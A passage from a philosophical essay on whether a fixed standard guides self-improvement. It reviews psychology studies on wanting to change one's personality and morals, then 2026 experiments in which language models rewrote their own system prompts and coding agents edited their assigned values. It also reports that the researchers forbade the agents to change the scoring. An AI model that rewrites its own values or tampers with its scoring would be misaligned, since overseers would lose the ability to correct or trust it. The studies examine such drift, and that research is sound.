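Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. In *Goals to change personality traits* (2014), Nathan Hudson (not the AI researcher mentioned earlier) and Brent Roberts developed a questionnaire about which of these traits people want to change, and found that the vast majority want to change something. The blog Good Medicine (2015) reports that the share of participants wanting to increase a trait ranged from more than 87 per cent for extraversion to more than 97 per cent for conscientiousness. Ticking such a box takes little effort, and studies that ask other questions find lower figures. Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, cite research across many countries in which an average of 60 per cent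 of young adults wanted to change their personality.

Many of these wishes may not be growth values, since someone might want to be more conscientious only to pass her exams. Wishes for moral improvement come closer to Ruth's, but they seem weaker. For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) surveyed 800 people and 958 others who knew them well. Both groups wanted less change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety and sociability, even after the researchers allowed for how much of each trait people already had. *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that 48 per cent of people in one of the samples put becoming less anxious among their top three goals, while 9 per cent included becoming more compassionate and 3 per cent included becoming more moral in general.

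Like Ruth, people may also be bad at seeing their own moral faults. Sun and Goodwin's participants mostly wanted to improve the non-moral traits they were weak in, but their goals for moral traits depended less on their present levels. Gander and Wagner compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by someone close to them, often a partner. The ratings agreed fairly well about how spiritual a person was (a correlation of 0.61, where 1 is the maximum) but hardly at all about how honest the person was (0.17).

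In two studies, Gander and Wagner questioned 2,792 German speakers and 6,787 English speakers about 24 "character strengths", such as kindness, hope and self-regulation. On average, people wanted more of all 24. They were less interested in the more moral strengths, but these also tended to be less closely linked to well-being. When the researchers analysed several features of each strength together, its link with well-being predicted how much people wanted to change it in both studies, but its moral value didn't. In the first study, 1,018 people each chose one strength to work on for eight weeks. Sixteen per cent chose self-regulation and fewer than 1 per cent chose fairness, but they had all signed up for a programme advertised as a way to increase well-being.

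For many people, then, the standard of improvement may be as ordinary as a happier life. A defender of the relocation claim could say that this is the fixed goal behind all their changes, although it would be a first-order goal rather than a growth value. The results also fit the explanation that what guides a change depends on what a person lacks at the time. People with little optimism especially wanted more hope, and people who felt unengaged in their daily lives especially wanted more zest. These surveys asked people about their goals only once, so to tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people through several changes and find out what guided each one.

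Spirituality was an exception to the rule that people want what they lack. The more spiritual people were, the more spiritual they wanted to become, while those with little spirituality rarely wanted more. The weak reading can explain this, because someone who sees no point in spirituality has no value by which more of it would count as an improvement.

Wanting to change seems to help. *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) describes two 16-week experiments in which people who wanted more of a trait tended to report having more of it by the end. But they had chosen at the start how they wanted to change, which Ruth can't do. In a review of research on morality and the self, Leach and Iyer (2023) write that people's wishes to be consistent and to think well of themselves can outweigh their wish to improve. So people can protect their present values without comparing futures the way Omohundro's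 argument describes.

### Whether a better person is still the same person

Watson tied a person's identity as an agent to her values, and many people have a similar intuition about moral values in particular. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one version of the story and rated the statement that the patient is still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average rating was 2.3 when Jim's mind stayed the same, 3.7 when he lost the memories of his life, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience.

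In a second study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait, and rated from 0 to 100 per cent how much each pill would change a person. The ratings averaged 61 for moral traits, 52 for personality traits and 39 for memories. Removing empathy and removing the trait of being a jerk both scored 64, so losing a vice seemed to change a person about as much as losing a virtue. *Investigating the Moral Self* likewise summarises work by Prinz and Nichols in which good and bad moral changes both disrupted a person's identity more than memory loss did.

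Other researchers have found that people treat good and bad changes differently. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) report a 2014 finding by Newman, Bloom and Knobe that people think of someone else's "true self" as morally good. A change for the better can therefore look like a person becoming who she always was. But Strohminger and Nichols note that whether people attribute a moral change to the true self depends on their own moral beliefs. Ruth's old friends might say that she has lost her way, while her new friends might say that she has found herself. Observers make these judgements by their own standards, whereas the relocation claim is about a standard that Ruth herself uses and protects.

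Some moral beliefs also seem more central to identity than others. Heiphetz et al. (2018) report that people think they would change more if they lost a widely shared moral belief, such as one about murder, than a controversial one, such as one about abortion. If any part of how people see themselves is fixed, it may be these widely shared moral beliefs rather than a wish to improve.

In the first study of Molouki and Bartels's *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (2017), 292 participants considered 40 of their own characteristics. One group imagined each characteristic improving, another imagined it worsening, and a third imagined it changing in an unspecified way. All three groups rated the result from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). Improvement averaged 27, worsening 50 and unspecified change 44, and the gap between improvement and worsening was widest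 for morality and personality. Later studies in the series showed that getting worse was more disruptive for people who had expected to get better. Molouki and Bartels suggest that people may see themselves as improving over time.

This is weaker support than it seems for the relocation claim, in which the upward path stays fixed. The word "improves" told participants that the change would be good, so they could simply imagine having more of what they already valued. Ruth doesn't know which of her views are wrong, so she is closer to the participants who imagined an unspecified change. They reacted almost as strongly as those who imagined getting worse, perhaps because they took "changes" to mean something unexpected and bad.

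Feeling that a change would leave you the same person is also different from wanting the change. A man who hates his temper might be delighted to become someone else, and another man might feel that he would still be himself with better morals but do nothing to acquire them. To test the last step of the relocation claim, researchers would have to offer people a way to lose their wish to improve and see who refused.

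### Language models that write their own instructions

With a language model, researchers can do something like rerunning a life from the same starting point, which nobody can do with Ruth's. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Developers can then steer the model with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that it reads before each conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one and tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself. It could then adopt the draft, reject it or declare that it had finished. With one exception, each run could go through at most 20 versions.

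Stroganov ran every model three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. One instruction set no goal, another was for the model to make itself happier, and the third was for it to create a better version of itself, using its own definition of "better". The third instruction comes closest to giving a model a growth value, but it also included a question about which values the model wanted to "preserve or enhance", which may have encouraged it to preserve some.

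The table shows how often each model declared that it had finished. The last three columns give the results of a blind test of changes the models made when told to improve.

| Model | Finished, all runs | Finished, improvement runs | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
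| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 0 of 3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When told to improve, the Claude models stopped after one or two versions. GPT-4o finished in only 11 per cent of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still hadn't finished.

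Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, from the first version onward. (GPT-4o meets this threshold for honesty only because Stroganov counted words such as "accurate" and "transparent".) A defender of the relocation claim might take these values to be the fixed standard, although the models added and dropped other parts of their prompts. In 22 of the 54 runs, a new version left out at least one of four themes (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that the previous version had mentioned. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

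The models had little opportunity to lose their values, because only their prompts changed and the same weights produced every version. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without giving them any prompt. Each model's final prompts matched its own answers better than the other models' answers. The recurring values therefore probably come from training. But a prompt that mentions honesty doesn't make a model honest, and the recurrence may reflect a fixed disposition to write such things rather than a fixed value that the model would defend.

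The blind test was the study's only measure of what the models did, as opposed to what they wrote about themselves. Stroganov had each model again answer questions that the models had used to test new versions, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The model, running on its old prompt, then judged the two answers without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

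In this test the old version judges its successor, as Marta judged each change by the commitments she held at the time. An agent that accepts only what is better by its present standard should usually prefer the successor's answers. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did, but five of its seven successes came from the first step, from no prompt to some prompt. GPT-5.1's old versions preferred their own answers by 8 to 3, often because the new answers were wordier. GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell any of its 20 pairs apart. It had announced a "remarkable evolution" in its fiftieth version, which differed from the forty-ninth mainly in adjectives and headings, such as "Unbounded" in place of "Enhanced".

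An agent can therefore keep making changes meant to improve itself without being able to tell whether they do. If it can't tell, it won't reliably resist a change for the worse. The models wrote 631 notes explaining their decisions, and none of the notes considered that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance.

Gemini-3 Pro came closest to open-ended change in one of its runs on happiness. It called itself the Weaver, then became the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead because it can't grow, and then the Resonator on the grounds that a gardener's responsibilities are a burden. The same few identities returned every four or five versions, which resembles Ruth's cycle between spontaneity and self-discipline. It is a weak example, though, because the model may have been generating variety rather than comparing the identities by any standard.

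The Claude models resemble Frankfurt's satisfied person, since they stopped when they saw no reason for further changes. Nobody then tried to change their prompts for them, so we can't tell whether they would have resisted. The exact rates are also uncertain because Stroganov ran each model only three times under each instruction and used Claude models to classify the values in the prompts. Newer models have since replaced all six.

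### Coding agents that could edit their values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) assigned values to agents instead of letting them write their own. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and worked on a program for 15 sessions, remembering earlier sessions only through the files it had saved. It began every session by reading a short statement of values. Agents assigned *openness* read that they should prefer bold changes and never regard anything as finished. Agents assigned *conservation* read that they should take small, well-tested steps and stop once they had solved a problem. A third statement was about beating existing records, and a fourth was about being useful to everyone. For comparison, some agents read that they had no values, and others read an irrelevant text about birdsong and evening light.

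On the six tasks combined, the agents with openness values scored higher than those with no values, and the agents with conservation values scored lower. The values stayed the same only because the researchers' software restored them before each session, so their stability doesn't show which values the agents would have kept otherwise.

In a further experiment, the agents could edit their values and carry the changes forward. The task came from a programming contest in which the program draws a boundary that should enclose many mackerel and few sardines. These are the average scores from ten runs of each kind:

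| Starting values | Values fixed | Values editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the openness and conservation agents shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. If the agents had treated their assigned values as final goals to protect, they would have copied those values unchanged from session to session, and the gap should have stayed about the same. The conservation agents even started with a statement that their objective was fixed and that they should "never redirect it". But the openness agents still did best and the conservation agents worst, so the starting values kept some influence.

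These scores don't measure the agents' values, however. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that the edited statements had grown to several times their original length and that most had become highly specific to the task. We can't tell from the scores alone whether an agent kept its original outlook and added practical advice or replaced the outlook entirely.

A defender of the relocation claim could say that the agents' real standard was the contest score. This fits the conservation agents, who did better once they could revise their values. The openness agents did worse, so the defender would have to say that they were aiming for a higher score but misjudged how to get it. That is possible, since no agent could see how it would have done with its original values.

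Even if the score was the agents' standard, they had no choice about keeping it, because the researchers had forbidden them to change the scoring, in a set of rules headed "not yours to revalue". To test the relocation claim directly, researchers could let agents change the scoring too, and check whether those trying to improve left it alone.
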